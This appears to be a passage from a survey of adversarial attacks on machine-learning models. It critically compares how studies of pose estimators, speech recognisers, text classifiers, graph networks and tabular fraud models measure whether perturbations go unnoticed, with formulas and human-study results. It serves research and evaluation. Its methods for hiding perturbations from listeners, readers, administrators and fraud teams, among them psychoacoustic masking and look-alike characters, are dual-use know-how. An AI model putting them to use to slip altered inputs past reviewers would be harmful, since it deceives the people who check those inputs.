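| Jumps 1 cm in and out along the forearm, alternating every frame | 1 cm | 1 cm | 36 m/s² | none |
| Stays 1 cm further out throughout | 1 cm | 1 cm | 0 | none |
| Swings 1 cm to either side about the elbow, once every 2 seconds | 1 cm | 0 | 0.1 m/s² | 2.3 degrees |

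The displacement is the same in every row. But the alternating wrist would visibly tremble, with added accelerations of more than three times gravity, while the slow swing would look like ordinary movement. A measure that penalises changes in bone length and acceleration would limit the search to changes like the slow swing.

That is sensible when the task is to recognise an action, because someone waving is still waving if the elbow is 2.3 degrees further open. When the task is to recover the pose, the elbow angle is part of the answer, and the slow swing is the only one of these changes that alters it. Measures of bone length and acceleration therefore do not penalise a slow change in the pose, which is what a pose program reports, just as neighbour distance does not penalise rotation. They could still be used in a pose attack if the researchers compared the program's output with the altered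 recording.

### What the attacks report

Published attacks on pose estimators mostly add pixel noise to photographs, and they report output errors in different units.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial samples for deep monocular 6D object pose estimation*, attacked programs that estimate an object's three coordinates and three angles of rotation. Several of these programs locate points on the object and then fit a pose to them in a step that has no gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore attacked a separate network that outlines objects, shifting its attention by 110 to 160 pixels. They changed each pixel value by at most 16 levels. The resulting pictures also caused errors in the pose programs. For one object, a bench vice, the share of poses within the 10% tolerance fell from 99.5% to 19.7%.

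By the calculation above, a perturbation limited to 16 levels moves a high-contrast object's true pose by far less than the tolerance, so the failures are genuine. The score doesn't show how large the errors are, because an error of 11% of the diameter counts the same as one of 300%.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LatentStealth*, attack programs that reconstruct a person's body, hands and face as a mesh. Their method passes the photograph through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures, and adds slight noise to the compressed version. It then adjusts the pixels directly. Despite the detour, noticeability is still a squared pixel distance. The objective is

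$$\max \; \|\hat\alpha - \alpha\|_2^2 + \|\hat\beta - \beta\|_2^2 + \|\hat\gamma - \gamma\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat x - x\|_2^2 \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the program's outputs for pose, body shape and facial expression, and the hats mark the altered picture. The sum mixes incompatible units again, this time on the output side.

It also measures the error from the program's own answer to the clean picture, which may be wrong. If that answer puts a wrist 40 mm to the left of its true position, an attack that moves the answer 80 mm to the right scores highly but leaves the true error at 40 mm. Such an attack can even reduce the true error. Li and colleagues report that some attacks occasionally did this, mostly among the methods they compared with their own, but the cause may have been different.

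Error is measured in millimetres against the recorded body positions. For the largest program, the average mesh error rose from 41.2 to 88.6 mm on one dataset, and the average joint error rose from 75.0 to 103.5 mm on another. Once each predicted mesh was rotated, scaled and shifted to fit the true one, the mesh error rose only from 24.6 to 43.9 mm. More than half of the added mesh error therefore came from the body's overall placement and size, and the rest from its posture and shape.

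Ordinary damage to the picture affected the mesh error less than adversarial perturbation did. The strongest random noise tested raised the error by 14%, to 47.2 mm, although the paper describes the effect of such noise as at most 1%. A white patch in the middle of the picture left the error at 41.2 mm. The patch is easy to see but harmless, so the error does not measure how noticeable a change is.

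Li and colleagues call their perturbations visually undetectable, based on example pictures and six automatic scores, including LPIPS and SSIM. They did not test this with viewers. The claim is plausible, because one of the scores implies an average change of about 1.1 levels per value, compared with about 11.5 for the basic attack they use as a comparison.

### What 36 people saw

In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) attacked several programs that mark body joints in photographs, and asked people how noticeable the changes were. The usual score counts a marked joint as correct if it lies within half a head's length of its true position. With changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value and 100 search steps, accuracy fell below 5% of its original value. Hips, knees and ankles were the easiest joints to displace, and heads and necks the hardest.

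For a program that also estimates depth, the average joint error rose from 60 to 360 mm, about the same as for a network with random weights. Some failures need a different measure, such as the number of people detected. A program that handles several people at once found an average of 2 people per picture before the attack and 119 afterwards.

To test visibility, Shah and colleagues showed 36 people 31 pairs of pictures, with the original on the left and the altered version on the right. Participants answered 1 for no visible difference, 2 for a visible difference that was not annoying, and 3 for an annoying one. Shah and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the ratings to estimate the chance that a change is perceptible. The last column of the table uses only the mean rating. With a mean of 1.96, for example, participants reported a difference in at least 48% of answers (if 48% were 3 and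 the rest 1) and at most 96% (if 96% were 2 and the rest 1).

| Limit (levels) | Mean rating | Reported chance of being perceptible | Possible share of answers reporting a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.0% | 7–14% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.1% | 8–15% |
| 4 | 1.44 | 17.3% | 22–44% |
| 8 | 1.96 | 47.9% | 48–96% |
| 16 | 2.54 | 77.9% | 77–100% |
| 32 | 2.86 | 97.8% | 93–100% |

For the smaller limits, the reported chances that a change is perceptible are too low to be consistent with the mean ratings. The figures match a calculation that counts a change as perceptible only when the rating on the fitted curve exceeds 2, but a rating of 2 already means that the participant saw a difference. Shah and colleagues emphasise that the mean stays below 2 for limits up to 8, which shows that people weren't annoyed on average, but they could still have noticed changes.

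They give no ratings for pairs of identical pictures. If people would report a difference in at most 14% of such pairs, the rate at the smallest limit, then the d-prime at 8 levels is at least about 1.0, slightly above the usual threshold. At 1 or 2 levels, people missed most changes, which supports the claim for LatentStealth. At 16 levels, the limit that Zhang and colleagues use and call imperceptible, people reported a difference at least three-quarters of the time. The rated pictures showed objects instead of people, and their noise came from a different attack, so the figure may not carry over exactly.

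The participants judged whether the pictures differed but did not mark the joints. An experiment could test both properties by having one group compare the pictures and another mark the joints in each version without seeing the other version. The average shift between the two sets of marks, beyond the normal disagreement between people marking the same picture, would estimate $\|T(x') - T(x)\|$. This shift would probably be close to zero for pixel noise of 8 levels, but it might account for much of the reported error when the perturbation smoothly deforms the body.

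## Sound, text, graphs and tables

Outside vision, the observer may be a listener, a reader, a fraud investigator or a program that checks a database. Measures of noticeability are most developed for sound, because engineers who compress music had long needed formulas for what people can't hear.

### Loudness in decibels

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, altered recordings so that a speech-to-text program transcribed them as any phrase they chose. A recording is a list of numbers, here 16,000 per second. They compared the largest number in the perturbation with the largest in the original:

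$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\max_i|\delta_i| \;-\; 20\log_{10}\max_i|x_i| .$$

The decibel measure is the L∞ norm of the perturbation on a logarithmic scale, relative to the peak of the recording. The average was −31 dB, so the perturbation's peak was about 2.8% of the recording's. The researchers compared this to the gap between background noise in a quiet room and a person talking, and they expected small enough perturbations to be imperceptible.

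Listeners often heard the perturbations. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) ran the same attack on another speech program, and people reported background noise in 66% of the altered recordings and 19% of the clean ones. Peak level doesn't show when a sound occurs or at what pitch, so a hiss at −31 dB may disappear under a loud vowel but stand out in the pause that follows. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) likewise notes that standard Lp distances correlate poorly with what people hear.

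### How one sound hides another

A loud sound can mask a quieter one, much as visual texture hides noise in an image. *Catch Me If You Can* (2021) gives the example of a television that drowns out the chirping of crickets. *Dompteur* (2021) describes three limits of hearing that an attack can use. Each frequency has a volume threshold below which people hear nothing, even in a silent room. A loud tone raises the threshold at nearby frequencies. The ear also needs time to recover from a loud sound, so the sound hides quieter ones that come just after it.

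Qin and colleagues calculate a threshold for every frequency and every moment in four steps:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 0.128 seconds and measure the power at each frequency. Set the scale so that the loudest frequency in each window has a level of 96 dB.
2. Find the maskers. These are frequencies that are louder than their neighbours, above the threshold in quiet, and the loudest within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands that match how the ear separates frequencies.
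3. For each masker, calculate the level that it hides at every other frequency.
4. Add up the power of all these individual thresholds and the threshold in quiet.

A masker with level $L$ at position $b_i$ on the Bark scale hides sounds at position $b_j$ up to

$$T = L - 6.025 - 0.275\,b_i + s\,(b_j - b_i), \qquad s = \begin{cases} 27 & b_j \le b_i \\ -27 + 0.37\max(L-40,\,0) & b_j > b_i . \end{cases}$$

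Suppose a window contains a single 1,000 Hz tone (8.5 Bark) at 96 dB. At its own frequency, the tone hides any sound below 87.6 dB. This threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies, but only 6.3 dB per Bark towards higher ones. The table shows whether the tone hides a 65 dB perturbation, which is 31 dB quieter than the tone, at different frequencies.

| Frequency of the perturbation | Distance from the tone | Threshold | Excess over the threshold |
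|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Hz | 1.37 Bark below | 50.7 dB | 14.3 dB |
| 1,200 Hz | 1.19 Bark above | 80.2 dB | 0 |
| 4,000 Hz | 8.75 Bark above | 32.7 dB | 32.3 dB |

All three perturbations measure −31 dB by Carlini and Wagner's formula, but according to this model, listeners should hear only two of them.

### From a threshold to a search

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) takes its hearing thresholds from the model that MP3 compression uses. At every step, it multiplies the gradient at each frequency by a factor between 0 and 1, rather than adding a term to the loss. The factor grows with the room left under that frequency's threshold, plus a tolerance $\lambda$. When no room is left, the factor is 0, which stops the search from adding more sound at that frequency but doesn't remove any existing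 excess.

Qin and colleagues turn the excess into a penalty. If $\bar p_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level at frequency $k$ and $\theta_x(k)$ is the threshold, each window contributes

$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{1025}\sum_{k} \max\big\{\bar p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\big\},$$

where 1,025 is the number of frequencies. In the example, the penalties are about 0.014 at 800 Hz, 0 at 1,200 Hz and 0.032 at 4,000 Hz. The search minimises the speech program's loss for the target phrase plus $\alpha\,\ell_\theta$.

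They found this hard to minimise from scratch, so they first look for a perturbation with a small peak, then switch to the masking penalty with no limit on the peak. They raise $\alpha$ by 20% every 20 steps if the attack is working, and lower it by 20% every 50 steps if it is failing.

The logarithm in the decibel scale also made the gradients unstable, so in practice they compare power instead. This changes which sounds the search reduces most. The excess at 4,000 Hz is more than twice the excess at 800 Hz in decibels, but only 4% larger in power, because the perturbation's own power is far above both thresholds. Comparing power therefore pushes the search much less strongly towards moving sound from a frequency where it is obvious to one where it is only just audible.

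A threshold for each frequency also makes projection easy, which is rare among perceptual measures. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked programs that remove background noise from speech. After each step, they shrank the perturbation to the threshold at every frequency where it was over. In the example, the perturbation would keep 19% of its amplitude at 800 Hz and all of it at 1,200 Hz. This worked better in their tests than a penalty method similar to that of Qin and colleagues.

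They also lowered all the thresholds by 12 dB, because listeners in earlier studies had heard perturbations designed to stay below them. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) instead raises the threshold by up to 40 dB, but also limits the perturbation's length. Two perturbations that both count as "psychoacoustically hidden" can therefore have limits that differ by 52 dB, a factor of about 400 in amplitude.

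The penalty has become common. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) uses it to hide perturbations that protect people's voices from cloning, and *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) adds a masking term with an adjustable weight to its loss.

Schönherr and colleagues' results show how much a tighter threshold weakens the attack. The table gives averages for spoken recordings after 500 steps. The word error rate compares the program's transcript with the attacker's phrase, so a low value means the attack worked. It can exceed 100% if the program outputs extra words. The last column includes only successful attacks.

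| Tolerance $\lambda$ | Word error rate | Average excess over the threshold | Recording's power relative to the perturbation's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.1% | 10.1 dB | 15.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB | 17.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB | 21.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB | 19.4 dB |

Even with no tolerance, the perturbations exceeded the threshold by 3.1 dB on average. (The printed formula for this average gives how far the perturbations fall below the threshold, but the paper describes it as the excess, and only that reading fits the results.) The last two columns show that the quietest setting depends on the measure used: it is a tolerance of 20 dB by the power ratio, but 0 dB by the masking threshold.

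### What listeners heard

Schönherr and colleagues had 22 people sit in a soundproofed room and type out what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% for original recordings and 12.61% for altered ones, and nobody understood a hidden command. The perturbation therefore left the words intelligible, but listeners could still have noticed it.

In a second test, participants rated several versions of a recording from 0 to 100 against the original, which was also hidden among the versions. The 27 people whose answers counted almost always gave the hidden original 100 and rated the altered versions lower. Thresholds clearly improved the ratings, but only one recording, of birdsong, had altered versions that often scored close to the original. Ratings were slightly, but not significantly, higher with no tolerance than with 20 dB, which agrees with the masking threshold rather than the power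 ratio.

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and asked each person one of three questions about 20 sets of recordings. The table compares the perturbations from Qin and colleagues' attack with those from the earlier attack, which limits only the perturbation's peak. Both attacks always produced the target phrase. The values of d-prime, the measure of detection introduced earlier, are calculated from the percentages.

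| Question | Answer counted | Clean recordings | Masked perturbation | Peak-limited perturbation | d-prime, masked | d-prime, peak-limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any background noise? | yes | 19% | 23% | 66% | 0.14 | 1.29 |
| Which of these two is more natural? | the original | – | 66% | 82% | 0.58 | 1.29 |
| Are these two identical? | no | 15% | 24% | 76% | 0.33 | 1.74 |

This is unusually good evidence for a measure of noticeability, because the listeners heard perturbations produced by minimising the measure rather than a fixed set of distortions. In all three tests, the masked perturbations stayed below a d-prime of 0.95, the conventional threshold. They are still audible, since listeners picked out the original in two-thirds of their answers when both versions were available.

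How noticeable the perturbation is depends on how hard the attack is. When the perturbation also had to survive simulated echoes in rooms of unknown shape, listeners reported noise in 83% of the altered recordings and 6% of the clean ones, a d-prime of 2.5. The false-alarm rate was down from 19%, which Qin and colleagues attribute to listeners having also heard recordings with obvious noise. About half of these attacks succeeded.

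Schwarzer and colleagues gave 15 audio researchers a harder test than an untrained listener would face. They heard an original and an altered recording, then had to say which of the two a third recording matched. They were right 59% of the time on average, but results varied widely between people and recordings. The paper reports that this is not significantly above 50%, but with 15 people and 12 pairs the test could easily have missed a real difference. In simulated rooms, Schwarzer and colleagues lowered the thresholds by only 6 dB and could hear slight crackling.

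Their attempts to measure damage to the output again show how learned measures fail as objectives. They wanted the denoising program to produce unintelligible speech, so they tried to lower its score from networks that rate speech quality. The search instead made the program output noise that fooled the rating network, so they switched to a fixed formula for intelligibility.

Masking thresholds apply only to added sound. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) also changed the pitch, speed and dynamic range of music. They had 200 volunteers judge 18,000 pairs of clips and compared the answers with common audio measures. Rank correlations ranged from 0.18 for signal-to-noise ratio to 0.44 for a distance based on a network trained on music. On forced choices, a measure built on a model of hearing reached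 only 0.31. Changes of speed may partly explain the low correlations. They misalign the two recordings, so a formula that compares them moment by moment gives a large distance even if they sound alike.

Liu and colleagues trained a network that reached 0.65. They simulated all the perturbations with random settings, some as obvious as a shift of five semitones, so the experiment tests how well measures rank audible changes. A search that minimised the network's distance might still find changes that are more noticeable than the distance indicates.

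### Edits to text

Text can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, the way sound can by adding a quiet hiss. For example, no word lies partway between "film" and "movie". A language model converts words into lists of numbers and has a gradient with respect to those numbers, but a small step along the gradient usually produces a list that matches no word. Attacks on text therefore try out replacements and use a measure of noticeability mostly to accept or reject each one.

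The simplest measure is edit distance, the smallest number of characters that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Changing "film" to "movie" takes five edits and keeps the meaning, while changing "the service was not good" to "the service was now good" takes one edit and reverses the meaning. Edit distance therefore suits deliberate misspellings, which readers can correct, but poorly predicts whether someone would object to a change of wording.

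Sentence embeddings come closer to meaning. A network turns each sentence into a vector $u$, and the similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} .$$

A cosine similarity of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which the TextFooler attack uses, correlates at 0.78 with human ratings of similarity on a standard set of sentence pairs. As with images, that correlation was measured on ordinary pairs, not on pairs selected by an attack's search.

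Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, separate four constraints that an attack on text may have to meet: keeping the meaning, adding no grammatical errors, staying within a maximum edit distance, and looking unmodified to someone who reads only the altered text. Which constraints matter depends on the reader. An edit that keeps the meaning usually keeps the correct label too, but replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the label if the task is to tell modern English from early modern English.

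TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with synonyms, were both presented as preserving meaning and grammar. Human judges rated whether the altered texts kept their meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler had changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". In a grammar check, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. Judges shown a mix of real and altered sentences identified them correctly 69.2% of the time.

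Morris and colleagues next used people's answers to set stricter limits. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum for sentences at 0.98, and rejected any edit that introduced a grammatical error. The table compares TextFooler before and after these changes.

| Collection of reviews | Meaning preserved (1–5), before | After | Attack success, before | After |
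|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (sentences about films) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of the original attack's success came from edits that the stricter limits exclude. The judges' accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell from 69.2% to 58.8%. If the judges used the best possible cut-off, d-prime fell from 1.0 to 0.44, so the remaining edits were fairly hard to spot without seeing the original sentence.

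The limit on word similarity mattered most. Removing it raised the attack success rate on the MR sentences from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. TextFooler had seemed stronger than GeneticAttack because the two attacks used different limits. With the same limits, GeneticAttack's search found slightly more successful edits, although it needed at least 40 times as many queries to the model.

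Morris and colleagues conclude that the language models of 2020 were fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar, at least against the search methods of that time. *Hearing the Unspoken* reports that attackers have since used large language models to write paraphrases and choose synonyms. These models rarely make grammatical errors, so a grammar check probably excludes few of their edits, and the main difficulty becomes judging whether the meaning has changed.

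### Identical on the screen

Two different sequences of text can look identical on a screen, because a computer stores text as numerical codes and different codes can produce the same image. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look the same in most fonts, and some codes display nothing. Boucher and colleagues showed that attacks can exploit such characters. Morris and colleagues write that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable, which is true of what a reader normally sees but not of text containing these characters.

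Replacing a character with one that looks identical but has a different code changes what a program processes without changing what a person sees. The edit distance is 1 when computed from the codes and 0 when computed from the displayed text, so a measure of what readers notice should compare the displayed text. A person can't tell the two texts apart side by side, however long they look, but a simple program can immediately list every unexpected character. Software that needs to treat the two versions alike can convert equivalent codes to a single one or read the text from its image.

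### When nobody looks at the whole network

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as research papers joined by citations or people joined by friendships. A classifier may use the links to predict each paper's subject, and an attacker may add or remove links to change the prediction. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (2023) points out that, unlike with images, people find it hard to see the difference between an original graph and an altered one. A drawing of thousands of links is too dense to compare by eye. Researchers therefore use a statistical test, rather than human viewers, to judge how noticeable the changes are.

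Zügner and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, test the degree distribution. A node's degree is its number of links. In many real networks most nodes have few links and a handful have very many, and the share of nodes with degree $d$ is roughly proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$, a power law. As *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) gives it, the estimate of the exponent for $n$ nodes is

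$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \log\!\big(d_i / (d_{\min} - \tfrac12)\big)},$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest degree that the test includes. The test fits one power law to both graphs together and then a separate one to each. The test statistic is twice the improvement in log-likelihood from fitting them separately. If it is small, one distribution describes both graphs well.

An ordinary test at the 5% level would detect a difference when the statistic exceeds 3.84. Zügner and colleagues set the limit at about 0.004, so low that even two independent samples from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time. By the formula, an attacker on a network with 2,000 nodes, an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum degree of 1 could add only one link between nodes that have one link each, but about 13 between nodes that have ten each.

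A strict limit doesn't help if the test doesn't measure the change. Suppose node A is linked to B, and C to D. Replacing these links with A–D and C–B leaves every node's degree the same, so the test statistic stays at zero. An attacker could repeat such swaps until hardly any original links remained.

*Structack* (2021) partly addresses this by adding a second test, on the local clustering coefficient, which is the share of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other. In a social network, it measures how many of someone's friends are also friends with each other. Swapping links usually breaks up such groups. An attack counts as unnoticeable only if neither test finds a difference. *Disttack* (2024) instead uses homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to resemble each other, and specifies the observers as database administrators and people defending against attacks. Its attack shifts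 homophily much less than two earlier attacks, but it is the only one of the three with homophily in its objective.

*On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reviews these choices and proposes a new measure. Many of the papers it covers use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 10,000 nodes in each graph, a gap of 0.019 is enough to reject a match at the 5% level. With 100 nodes, the gap must reach 0.19, so an attack could raise the degree of nearly a fifth of the nodes and still pass. Passing the test on small graphs is therefore weak evidence that the distributions match, as with the small user studies discussed earlier.

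These tests also assume that the two graphs are independent samples, but the altered graph is a copy of the original with a few changes. Their textbook error rates therefore don't give the chance that an administrator would notice the changes. An administrator without a clean copy can't compare the two graphs, and would have to judge whether the altered graph looks normal on its own.

In one approach from the 2025 review, Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs for which the best possible classifier is known, and checked whether an attack changed that classifier's answers. This measures whether the attack changed the correct answer, not whether anyone would notice it. Attacks on programs that recover pose can also change the correct answer. The method works only for artificial graphs, because nobody knows the best classifier for a real one.

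### A row that somebody checks

People can read the values in a table of loan applications or card payments, and *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) notes that they spot altered values in a table more readily than altered pixels. But they don't give every column the same attention.

Ballet and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, build this into an Lp norm. They multiply the change in each column by a weight $v_j$, which stands for how likely an expert is to examine that column:

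$$d_v(\delta) = \|\,v \odot \delta\,\|_p .$$

In practice, their attack takes each weight from the correlation between a numerical column and the outcome. This assumes that experts look at the columns that best predict the outcome, but a bank might always check a customer's address, even if it doesn't help predict the outcome. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), which deals with fraud detection, uses a norm that combines each column's importance to the model with a yes-or-no entry for whether the fraud team checks that column.

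A weighted norm can still be smaller for a change that produces an impossible row than for one that produces a possible row. Suppose a 22-year-old applicant has worked for 3 years, earns £30,000 a year and has 2 bank accounts. The table shows three changes to this row, each to a single column. They are measured in standard deviations of that column to make them comparable.

| Alteration | Change | Weight | Weighted distance | What a clerk could notice |
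|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises to £34,000 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | nothing, without other records |
| Years of work rise to 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | the applicant started work at 11 |
| Accounts rise to 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | nobody has 2.6 accounts |

The weighted distance ranks the impossible number of accounts as the least noticeable change and the believable income as the most noticeable. Without weights, the income would have ranked as the least noticeable. The weights reasonably describe where a clerk looks, but a strange value can draw the clerk's attention to a column they would normally skip.

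Allowing only whole numbers easily fixes the number of accounts, and a range can exclude values that never occur, such as an age of 190. Eleven years of work is within the normal range for its column, so excluding it requires a rule that relates years of work to age. If nobody starts work before 16, the applicant can have worked for at most 6 years.

A quadratic distance can express looser dependencies. If $M$ is the inverse of the table's covariance matrix, and age and years of work have a correlation of 0.9, raising years of work alone by one standard deviation gives a squared distance of 5.3. Raising both by one standard deviation gives only 1.05, because older people have usually worked for longer. But this formula assumes that the columns are linearly related, and it can't handle categories such as "rents" or "owns".

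*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) mainly requires altered rows to be consistent with the rest of the data. It shows that the fast gradient sign method, applied to a census table, produces rows that visibly depart from the original distribution. Limiting the size of each change does not preserve the relations between columns or keep categories valid. The observer may be a program that looks for unusual rows, which needs only the altered row and a collection of normal ones. An attack that keeps to common combinations of values could change a row greatly without being flagged, but the applicant the row describes, who knows the true values, would see the change immediately.
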